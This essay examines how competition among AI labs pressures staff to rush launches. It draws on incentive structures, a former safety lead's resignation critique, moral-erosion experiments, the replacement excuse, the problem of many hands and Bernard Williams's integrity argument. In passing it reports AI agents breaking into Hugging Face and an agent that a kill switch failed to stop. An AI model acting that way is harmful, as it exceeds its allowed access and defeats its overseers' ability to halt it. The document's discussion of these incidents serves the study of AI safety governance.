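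Without such a measure, the burden of proof falls on the person who wants to slow down. James, a doctoral student, spent an internship looking for evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong. Charts show the benefit of shipping within days, but they don't show the harms that were avoided by waiting. Some colleagues learned to avoid the subject. Kate, who had worked in several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead told them that she could help them make a better product. This tactic works well for faults that customers notice, but it fails when customers like a product that harms someone else.

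People who slow a launch may hurt their own careers. Promotions depend on the metrics, and Sam said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. The volunteers in the 2019 interviews had trouble fitting their ethics work into performance reviews. For *It's About Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 on several continents. Even though engineers are well paid and hard to replace, many in the study could not resolve their ethical concerns. Their reasons included company incentives and personal insecurity, such as having a visa or a family that depended on the job.

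Companies allocate resources by the same priorities. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment until he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that OpenAI never gave his team the promised fifth of the company's computing power. Without chips, safety researchers can't run the experiments that would make their memos convincing.

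Some of this pressure comes from the need for revenue and has nothing to do with safety tests. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. The company had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Hitzig expected these promises to weaken as the business came to depend on the income. In the same week, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, saying he had constantly felt pressure there "to set aside what matters most". He did not say in that passage who was applying the pressure, and his worries went well beyond AI.

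Shares in the company add a less obvious incentive. They usually *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years. Suppose an engineer joins a lab and receives shares worth $2 million that vest in equal parts over four years. If she resigns after one year, she keeps $500,000 and gives up $1.5 million. If she stays and her objection delays a model, and investors then value the company 5% lower, she loses $100,000 on paper. This can affect her even if she is not greedy, because she may notice that the colleagues who would support her objection stand to lose money too.

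Equity can also make it easier to refuse work. An engineer whose shares have all vested, and who has sold some, can afford to turn down work that a new graduate with rent to pay cannot. Until 2024, however, departing OpenAI staff risked losing even their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company.

### New managers and small exceptions

Most ethics staff lack formal power, so they depend on knowing the right people, and reorganisations break those connections. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects earlier colleagues had tried. He thought his company treated its structure like a website, making small changes whenever they might improve a metric.

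An evaluator in a lab could lose a lot in such a change. She may have spent a year teaching one product manager which warnings matter. When he moves to another team, she has to start again with someone who knows her only as the person who wants more time. Any verbal promise to fix a fault after launch will probably be forgotten. The end of Platformer's cycle, when a whole safety team is gone, is the extreme case, but smaller moves do some of the same damage without making the news.

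Standards can also slip without any change to the organisation chart. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Engineers had not expected this damage, but each safe return made it look more acceptable. The people involved mostly believed they were following the rules.

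Skipping checks is a hard habit to resist because a team can often do it many times without a failure. Suppose that skipping a certain check carries a 2% chance of a serious failure at each launch. A team that skips it for ten launches has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of having no serious failure. Most teams would then conclude that they had never needed the check, and a team under pressure from a rival would be eager to reach that conclusion sooner.

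When executives make exceptions to safety rules, employees find it easier to do the same. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Shortly before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they discovered a breach of the Safety Board's protocols, according to an article in The Atlantic summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* The article, which draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, also reports that Altman seemed to be trying to get round safety processes to save time. One breach does not establish a habit, but an engineer who hears that her chief executive treats a review as optional may take her own reviews less seriously.

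### "The time for trial and error is over"

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI that week. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, an average of one every three and a half months. He therefore knew the release process about as well as anyone who has criticised it in public.

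Robinson wrote that OpenAI fails to take the care he believes is needed as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He did not blame his former colleagues, who he said "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", in an excerpt published in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. He criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. This had served the company well when failures were small, but he argued that AI systems had become dangerous enough to need something closer to perfection the first time. Nuclear power stations and busy airports work this way, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake does not cause a disaster. His examples included the attack on Hugging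 Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

As far as Robinson knew, none of his colleagues had worked on keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He wanted labs to rely more on that kind of expertise. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it in place before anyone built much more capable systems.

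His explanation is only partly about competition. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him attributing the approach to people who "have succeeded through their extreme confidence" and who expect to solve problems as they arise. If he is right, OpenAI would take too many risks even without rivals, and a pact between the labs would give its staff more time but wouldn't change how they used it. But confidence and competition can also reinforce each other. A race rewards managers who promise to have everything ready on time, so a company may promote more of them over several years.

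Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight for a different way of thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Changing how a company works requires colleagues with time to listen, and his were already preparing the next launch.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It said it was also working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The training stops of the previous summer support the claim about pausing. But a company can halt training twice in a year and still rush its work the rest of the time, so the stops don't resolve the complaint about ordinary weeks.

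Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" in a comment that thezvi reprints. He thought practices that had been adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, who wrote with Askell and Hadfield about cooperation between labs, regretted helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment". He thought companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but that the term had become an excuse to ship products with known faults. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a great success because it had shown the industry that going much further might be too dangerous.

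roon's defence works for surprises. A lab could hardly have predicted every way in which millions of people would use a chatbot. It does not cover a known fault that a team leaves in place to meet a date, and it offers little comfort if the lesson arrives as a disaster that nobody can undo.

Robinson is one witness, and he had just resigned. But thezvi observes that Robinson was not especially worried about human extinction, so he is harder to dismiss as someone who arrived with a fixed belief. Much of his account also matches what people at other companies told interviewers years earlier, when products were less powerful and deadlines came from investors.

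### When the race arrives as an order to use AI

At companies that deploy AI, competition tends to reach staff as an instruction to use it. The chief executives Axios described in 2025 did not have to write code themselves, since that was their developers' job.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts in which developers discussed low-quality AI output at work. The most common topic, in about a quarter of the posts the researchers classified, was the causes of this output, such as cost-cutting and badly chosen incentives. Some developers said their employers imposed AI tools on them without a real choice. One wrote that sellers promote AI as "a supposed competitive advantage in development time". Another compared it to sending work offshore, where the task becomes cheaper but the effort of supervising and fixing it grows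 sharply.

A programmer who saves time by generating two thousand lines of code in an afternoon can create work for a colleague, who must check them by hand. On one team, six reviewers faced 30 submissions a day, or five each if every submission needed one reviewer. Some reviewers felt they were the first humans to look at the code. The programmer's output still looks excellent on any chart that counts submissions.

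The researchers found these posts by searching for "ai slop", a phrase that people who are happy with their tools seldom use, so the posts cannot show what share of developers feel this way. Nobody checked the posters' accounts of their workplaces. The posts also date from 2025 or earlier, and coding tools have improved a great deal since. Better tools would reduce the number of bad submissions, though they may increase the total reviewers have to read.

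Baltes and colleagues compare the result to a *tragedy of the commons*, in which each person gains by using a shared resource but together they ruin it. Here the resource is reviewers' attention. This is a collective action problem, like the race between labs, but developers in one company have a common superior and rival labs don't. A manager can refuse submissions of more than 500 lines, or require authors to read their own code before anyone else has to, and both rules appear in the posts. She doesn't need a competitor's agreement, and she can drop a rule next month if it turns out to be a mistake. Even curl, a widely used data-transfer project run largely by volunteers, could act alone. It stopped offering rewards for finding security faults after worthless AI-generated reports had used up its maintainers' time.

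Waiting may also make adoption go better. Übellacker (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, interviewed seven experts who had introduced AI in organisations. He found that staff formed more realistic expectations after trying the tools and seeing their faults, especially when colleagues helped one another. He also found that organisations adopted AI more sustainably when they turned those lessons into formal rules. Seven interviews cannot show how much delay is worthwhile, but a manager told that every month of trials is a month lost to competitors can use these findings to reply that staff spend part of that month learning what the system gets wrong.

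A company that deploys AI and feels it cannot wait is in a different position from a lab that says the same. A bank that postpones its chatbot for six months may lose some customers or pay more for staff, but it can watch how a rival's chatbot performs and then buy a better system.

The bank has far less say than a lab over how fast AI advances. It does not decide when the lab will train its next model, and if the lab retires the version the chatbot runs on, the bank has to test and install a replacement on the lab's timetable. The person who does that work may get two weeks because someone at the lab chose a launch date with a competitor in mind.

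## Do people act worse when someone else would do it anyway?

A tester who signs off a rushed launch may tell herself that a colleague would have signed if she had refused. This is the *replacement excuse*, "if I don't do it, someone else will", and people use it far beyond AI. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron before it went bankrupt in 2001, said that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote him as an example in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*.

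Fastow thought the excuse was morally worthless, but it can still change what people do. Economists have measured this effect, mostly by offering students money to let something bad happen.

### A mouse for ten euros

In 2013 two of these economists, Armin Falk and Nora Szech, published an experiment in which people in Bonn chose between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. If a participant refused the money, a healthy young mouse would live for about two years. If the participant took it, the experimenters would gas the mouse, and they had already shown the participant a video of how they would do it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that someone else would have killed if not for the experiment, but participants did not know this when they chose.

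Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others took part in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20 and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%, according to Discover. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. If they were right, competition between AI companies might make their staff less scrupulous, even without anyone telling them to be.

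In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir noticed that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had ten rounds, so either the market or the repetition could have caused the difference. They varied the two separately in an experiment with 666 participants in Zurich. Participants could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the surgery for 10 francs or less.

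| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference, but repetition made a large one. Part of the increase arose because both teams judged each person by the lowest price she accepted in ten rounds. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57%, still well above 41%.

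The average price hardly changed from round to round, so people did not become steadily more selfish. But about 60% of those who decided ten times outside a market changed their price at least once. In their most selfish round, 89.5% of this group would give up the surgery for 10 francs or less, compared with 42.1% in their least selfish round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good choice as permission for a later bad one, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. Similarly, an AI tester could keep the same average standard across ten launches and still let one dangerous model pass.

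Bartling and colleagues show that the mouse experiment could not establish that markets corrupt people, though they do not claim that markets never do. The experiment was also a poor test of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because a seller who refused to deal with her only buyer always saved the mouse.

### One person in eight

A person is *pivotal* if her choice alone decides whether an outcome happens. To test how people act when they are less likely to be pivotal, Falk and colleagues put 128 people into groups of eight. Each group had eight mice, and each member privately chose whether to take €10. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died.

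Suppose each of the other seven members takes the money with probability one half. The eighth member's refusal saves the mice only if all seven also refuse, which has a probability of (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. Her refusal therefore saves an average of 8/128, or one sixteenth, of a mouse. She gives up €160 per mouse saved, while someone deciding alone could save a mouse for €10. How much she believes her refusal matters depends heavily on what she expects the others to do. If she thinks each of them has only a 10% chance of taking the money, she expects her refusal to save the mice in 48% of cases (0.9^7).

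In the groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone. The difference is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The people who decided alone also appear to be the same 124 as in the 2013 study, so the two mouse experiments are not fully independent. Even so, every group contained at least one person who took the money, so all the groups' mice died.

Participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were much more likely to take the money. Someone who minds the death of eight mice as much as losing €40 would refuse €10 if the decision were hers alone. In a group, she takes the money if she thinks her chance of being pivotal is below one in four, because refusing then prevents an expected loss of less than €10. If she takes it, everyone else becomes less likely to be pivotal, so someone with stronger scruples may take it too. Falk and colleagues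 estimate that with enough experience, almost everyone who weighs consequences in this way would take the money.

Even among participants who were certain that they could not save the mice, 17.9% refused the money.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a donation for children with cancer. A person deciding alone could keep €10 or have the experimenters give €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if nobody kept the money. Of the 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of the 120 in groups. All the groups lost their donation, and when their members unexpectedly had to choose again, the share who kept the money rose to 70.8%, while it barely changed among people deciding alone. Repetition by itself therefore had little effect here, unlike in Zurich, though these participants chose only twice and Falk and colleagues counted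 each round separately.

Another 240 people chose in turn, knowing what earlier members of their group had done. Falk and colleagues' figures imply that about 32% took the money while the donation was still intact, and about 95% did once someone had destroyed it. A frontier lab whose rival has just released a risky model is in a similar position, except that a second risky model can add to the danger, while taking the money after the donation was destroyed did no further damage to it.

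In the simultaneous charity groups, participants greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, and so did outside observers who were paid for accurate guesses. When participants learned that their restraint had achieved nothing, they behaved worse. AI staff may instead underestimate their chance of making a difference if colleagues who would support a delay are keeping quiet.

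Some people prefer to have less influence over a morally questionable outcome. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman note in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that almost a third of participants in an earlier study by Falk and Szech (2016) paid to make their own decisions less likely to determine such an outcome. An engineer with the same preference might like a job in which no release decision is clearly hers.

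### When a norm defeats the excuse

People who believe they are replaceable do not always behave worse. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested this in a series of experiments. Their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reports that people did not use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway if a social norm condemned the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. In a 2015 talk, Bartling had described people facing a clear norm as behaving as if they considered only their own conduct. The version published under the same title in 2023 is more cautious, concluding only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

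Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm can also fail. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each successive trade was less profitable, until a buyer and seller had only €0.20 to share. In one version, each person could make at most three trades, so anyone who held back reduced the total. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so trading could continue even if someone held back.

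When traders were fully replaceable, 83% attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, compared with 32% when each could make three trades and 16% when each could make only one. The fully replaceable traders behaved much as if they did not care about the vaccines.

To test whether a few unscrupulous people had done most of the trading, Ziegler and colleagues also formed groups of people with similar, middling moral preferences. These groups traded just as much. In another experiment, the researchers showed some traders a past session in which many people had been active, and others a session in which few had. Traders who expected more competition traded more, which is good evidence that believing they were replaceable caused some of the harm.

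The traders still knew that people disapproved of trading, and rated it about equally inappropriate in every version of the market, but they had stopped following the norm. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 finding. One possible reason for the difference is that Ziegler and colleagues' traders could see others collect the profit they had passed up, and seeing this may make people less willing to follow a norm they still profess.

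The excuse may also weaken the norm against selfish choices. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) asked 2,414 Germans to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions. For example, a flight from Munich to Paris cost €25 less than the train but emitted 156 kg more carbon dioxide. The choices were hypothetical, but for some participants the researchers paid out the money saved or paid for a matching cut in emissions. One group read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, such statements led to more selfish choices, especially for travel and clothing. People who read them also thought selfish choices were more common, and their view of what others would find acceptable changed.

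Danzer and Holzmann told another group that the seat might stay empty if they did not take the flight, and this excuse worked even better. An AI company that has spent a fortune training a model can similarly argue that not releasing it would be a waste.

AI staff have clear norms about some parts of their work but not others. Nearly all of them would presumably condemn a tester who invented a safety result, even if a colleague might have done the same. There is no similar agreement among them that helping to train a more capable model is wrong, as the signatories' comments on *Pacing the Frontier* showed. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement excuse will therefore do more to keep people on a training run than to make them lie about its results.

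### What happens to the discomfort

These experiments recorded what people did with the money, but very little about how they felt afterwards. Psychologists and ethicists have several explanations of how people live with taking part in something they think is harmful.

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that people feel less responsible when others could also act. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in 1968 by having students talk over an intercom with a stranger who then seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Darley and Latané noticed that many of the students who had not helped were trembling or sweating, even though sharing the responsibility should also have made each of them feel less guilty.

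Falk and colleagues note that one helper is enough to rescue the victim of a seizure, whereas in their own groups one person who refuses €10 can't save the mice if somebody else takes it. AI companies face both situations. If five engineers have seen a dangerous fault, only one of them needs to report it, but each may expect another to do so. Stopping the whole industry from building something requires everyone who could build it to hold back.

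Albert Bandura described *moral disengagement*, in which people keep their moral standards but find ways to avoid condemning themselves for breaking them. They may say that the harm serves a higher purpose, compare it with something worse, give it a harmless name, or blame whoever gave the order. Employees at a frontier lab can excuse their own work in the same way by saying "our rivals are less careful than we are." That may also be true, so an employee who says it is not necessarily disengaged.

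Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick's 2004 paper "Ethical Fading" describes how people stop seeing the ethical side of a decision. A morally disengaged manager has an answer ready if you ask whether a launch is right, but one whose ethics have faded is surprised by the question because he thought he was deciding about a schedule. In an earlier experiment, Tenbrunsel and Messick asked people to play factory managers whose industry had agreed to limit pollution. Weak inspections with small fines made them less cooperative than no inspections, apparently because they began to treat the agreement as a business calculation. Weak enforcement of a pact between AI labs could backfire in the same way.

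The term *moral distress* comes from nursing. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced it in 1984 to describe knowing the right thing to do when institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. A nurse may believe that a treatment only prolongs a dying patient's suffering but have no authority to stop it. Her discomfort persists because she still sees the ethical problem and doesn't feel that the responsibility belongs to others.

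Diffusion of responsibility, moral disengagement and ethical fading predict that the discomfort will lessen, while moral distress predicts that it will last. AI staff who have spoken publicly, such as Jason Wolfe and Mrinank Sharma, sound distressed, and so do the people in the private chats that the New York Times described.

But these people had a reason to speak. An engineer whose discomfort has faded has nothing to confess to a reporter, so public statements make distress look more common than it is. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed often left such harms to others, which sounds more like diffusion of responsibility. Others, such as Neel Nanda, believe their work makes AI safer. If they are sincere, they have no wrongdoing to excuse and may feel no conflict about staying.

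An employee can also be distressed and disengaged at once: she may hate what her company is doing and take some comfort from thinking she cannot prevent it. Moral distress in Jameton's sense requires a constraint that actually blocks the right action, and her distress about the company does not show that she had no choice about her own task. To find out whether discomfort lasts, researchers would have to question the same employees, including those who never complain, in confidence before and after several launches.

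### From the experiment to the AI company

Participants in these experiments gave up about €10, while an AI engineer who resigns may give up more than a million dollars in shares. The larger sum makes staying more tempting, but the harm she fears is also far worse than the death of a mouse. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate what proportion of engineers would refuse. But engineers, like the participants, probably respond to how much difference they think they make.

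The participants were also strangers who could not talk to one another. Falk and colleagues paid them in sealed envelopes so that nobody, including the person handing them over, knew what each participant had earned. AI staff know their colleagues and can ask what they would do. Their reputations might also encourage restraint in a team that admires caution, or discourage it in one that admires fast launches.

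Most participants made one or two choices, or ten within an hour and a half, whereas an AI employee makes related choices for years and sees some of the results. The second charity round suggests that a long series of failed objections would make people give up. But an employee who once managed to delay a release has learned that she can make a difference, and no participant in the simultaneous groups had that experience.

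The largest difference between the experiments and AI work is that the harm in the experiments was certain and almost everyone disapproved of it. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most participants would judge taking 20 francs instead of funding the surgery, and 61 said most would call it inappropriate. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether their work will lead to disaster or prevent one. Ziegler and colleagues cite evidence that people use uncertainty about a charity's impact as an excuse not to give, so doubt about AI's dangers could make it easier to accept the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. But an engineer who keeps working may have judged that the benefits outweigh the dangers, and an observer can't tell whether she has done so or is making an excuse.

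The replacement argument also changes when the substitute would act differently. In the mouse experiments, the mice die whichever participant takes the €10, but a lab may say that its rivals would build the same model with fewer precautions. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made this kind of argument in 2016 when he told the House of Commons that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would soon supply the arms instead. None of the group experiments lets a participant do the harmful thing more carefully than her replacement would, so they cannot show how persuasive people find this version of the argument.

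Falk and colleagues' groups were vulnerable because the harm did not need everyone's consent. An AI company can change that rule for its own launches. If all eight members of a review panel must approve a model before release, any one of them can stop it, and nobody else's signature can replace hers. The panel could still fail as Darley and Latané described, if each member leaves it to another to object. To prevent that, the company could require each reviewer to record her decision before seeing the others', and refuse to count silence as approval.

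## Is an employee responsible for what the whole industry does?

If all eight members of a panel must approve a model before its release, each of them is clearly responsible for approving it. Responsibility for the rest of a frontier lab's work is harder to trace. Thousands of people contribute to one model, several labs build similar ones, and harm may come years later through a customer none of them has met.

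### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. People usually blame whoever is in charge, or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility, and he prefers to judge each person's responsibility separately.

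Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, asks whether a person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses her only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson thinks officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean only that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. Lab executives who blame the race on their rivals are in a similar position, because they still choose how many weeks of testing a model gets even though they did not choose to have competitors.

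Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. It is hard to say who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but easier to say who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, no single employee is responsible for "the AI race", but whoever leaves four bad test runs out of a safety report is responsible for that omission.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. She found the problem at four levels: nobody in a company makes all the decisions about a program, separate groups of engineers write its parts, it depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault rather than the code. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated her analysis for machine learning. Some people choose the data and define the task, others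 train many versions of a model and pick the best, and others monitor it in use. A small company may then adapt a model released by a large one, so that one component of its product is already the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing harm through this chain is a technical problem that people can solve.

They also warn against blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. People at OpenAI chose how to monitor the agents that broke into Hugging Face, though such agents are more tempting to blame than a bullet because they seem to have chosen their target.

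The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is, which he calls a "problem of no hands". In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think people are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. In other work, they distinguish a *responsibility void*, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, where different people are responsible for different features of it.

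When several teams make changes to a model that are safe separately but dangerous together, each team may be responsible only for its own change. But whoever decided that nobody needed to test the combination is responsible for that decision, so responsibility here is probably fragmented rather than void.

### The replacement argument

The replacement excuse usually takes up one sentence, but it relies on three premises:

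1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if I had done it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the result worse than it would otherwise have been.

Therefore, it is not wrong for me to do this work.

The first two premises are predictions, which may be true of one employee and false of another. The third is a moral principle, which an employee can reject even if she admits that she is easy to replace.

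Thompson objects that if one person can be excused because someone else would have done the same thing, everyone may be excused. Suppose either of two testers can sign a release, and each would sign if the other refused. The one who signs can say that her colleague would have signed anyway, and he could have said the same about her if he had signed. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it without a substitute. Without the colleague, the release would have needed the tester's signature, so she helped cause it.

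A defender of the excuse could reply that neither tester did anything wrong, and that the company is at fault for employing two people who would sign anything. This is consistent, but it means a company can clear its staff of wrongdoing by hiring enough people who would sign anything.

### A bean from every plate

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover concedes that the argument is very hard to challenge for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. He is himself a *consequentialist*, someone who judges acts only by their consequences, and he accepts that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he thinks people often believe they make no difference when they do.

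*Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for a Pomona College ethics course, explains several of these mistakes, including a *size illusion*. A donor who knows that her money will not end a famine wrongly concludes that it will not matter to anyone, when it may save somebody's life. Similarly, a safety researcher who cannot make AI safe may still prevent one serious accident.

Another mistake is to count a very small harm as no harm. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, each with 100 beans on a plate. If each bandit took one villager's plate, each would clearly have done wrong. Instead, each takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all lose their lunch, and each bandit still ends up with 100 beans. Under Glover's *principle of divisibility*, each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the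 harm, which is one lunch. By the same principle, if 1,000 researchers together bring a dangerous model forward by 1,000 hours, each is responsible for one hour.

The principle applies to harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. Elections work differently, because extra votes don't change the result once a candidate has a majority. Both patterns occur in an AI lab, where training a model takes thousands of small contributions but a committee may approve its release by vote.

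Divisibility is a reply to "my part is too small to matter", but not to "someone else would do my part". If a 101st bandit is ready to replace anyone who stays at home, the villagers lose their lunch whatever any one bandit does. So it matters how likely the replacement is and how much he would take.

### How much does a leaver take away?

Suppose an engineer leaves a frontier lab, and the lab has a 90% chance of replacing her with someone 80% as productive. On average, the lab would keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of her contribution, so her departure removes 28% of it. In general, if *p* is the chance of replacement and *r* is the replacement's relative productivity, the share she removes is 1 − *pr*. The next table uses invented figures to show how much this share varies over two years.

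| Situation | *p* | *r* | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common skills, many applicants | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3% |
| The engineer above | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% |
| The same engineer, but filling her post takes six months | 0.9 | 0.8, for 18 of 24 months | 46% |
| Scarce skills | 0.5 | 0.6 | 70% |

The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway is weakest for the people labs compete hardest to hire. A lab that pays a researcher millions of dollars evidently doubts that the next applicant would do as well. This could change as AI systems take over more of the research, since a lab might then give a departing researcher's work to a system it already has.

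These figures measure the lab's loss, which may differ from the industry's. If the lab hires her replacement from a rival, the rival has a vacancy to fill, and so on until someone joins from outside the industry. The industry loses her contribution minus whatever that newcomer adds. If she moves to a rival herself, the industry may lose nothing.

The engineer may also do work that makes AI safer. Suppose she adds 10 units of danger a year by making models more capable and removes 4 by finding faults, for a net 6. A replacement who was 80% as productive but did no safety work would add 8 units, or 7.2 on average if there is a 10% chance that nobody replaces her. Her departure would then raise the danger from 6 units to 7.2. But if her replacement did proportionally as much safety work, he would add 4.8 units, or 4.3 on average, and her departure would reduce the danger.

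So it is not enough that she works on safety, because her successor might do so too. If he would do no safety work, she reduces danger by staying as long as her own safety work removes more than 2.8 units, or 28% of the danger she adds. She has to estimate all this herself, even though her salary and shares depend on the answer. Some of her safety work may also speed up the race, since a lab can sell a more reliable model sooner.

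Even a small share matters if the possible harm is large enough. If her work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be 8,000 lives, and leaving would avert 28% of that loss, or 2,240 lives. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and a colleague who expects AI to cure diseases could use the same calculation to conclude that leaving would lead to more deaths. But the calculation shows that being one employee among thousands is a poor reason to ignore the effects of one's work.

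### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied that such sums settle what a person should do. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he describes George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife works to support them, which is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get George a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples who would probably push the research harder. The older man is helping George partly because this rival alarms him.

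A *utilitarian*, a consequentialist who wants to produce as much happiness as possible, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He holds that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. People also have commitments they take seriously "at the deepest level". If George must abandon his whenever somebody less scrupulous wants the same job, other people's plans determine how he lives. Williams calls this an attack on George's *integrity*, because it separates his actions from his convictions.

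Consequentialists reply that George's refusal does not help the people his rival's weapons kill. Glover discusses the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's resolve that even if lies rule the world, they should not do so through him, and suspects such people of being possessive about their own virtue. Williams (1981), in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, answers that this charge fits only someone who cares more about his self-image than about what the situation requires. A chemist may be self-indulgent if he refuses because he wants to be a man who refuses, but he is not if he refuses because of what nerve gas does to people.

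Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) gives another utilitarian reply, that people should ask whether their commitments are worth having. George's zealous rival may be as committed to weapons research as George is to opposing it, so integrity alone cannot justify a refusal. George also needs to be right, or at least reasonable, about the weapons.

Williams did not think a person should always refuse. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, though he denies that this is obvious.

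An employee who believes her presence makes extinction less likely may think she is more like Jim than George, because so many lives are at stake. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and Williams's later essay discusses only choices where it is certain "beyond reasonable doubt" that refusal will lead to something worse. A lab employee rarely knows who would replace her, whether her managers would listen if she stayed, or whether the model will do harm.

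George also opposes chemical weapons altogether, while many worried lab staff want AI to be built, but more slowly. Building it may not violate any of their commitments, although approving a model they think is unsafe would. Integrity therefore gives them a stronger reason to withhold approval from such a model than to turn down the job.

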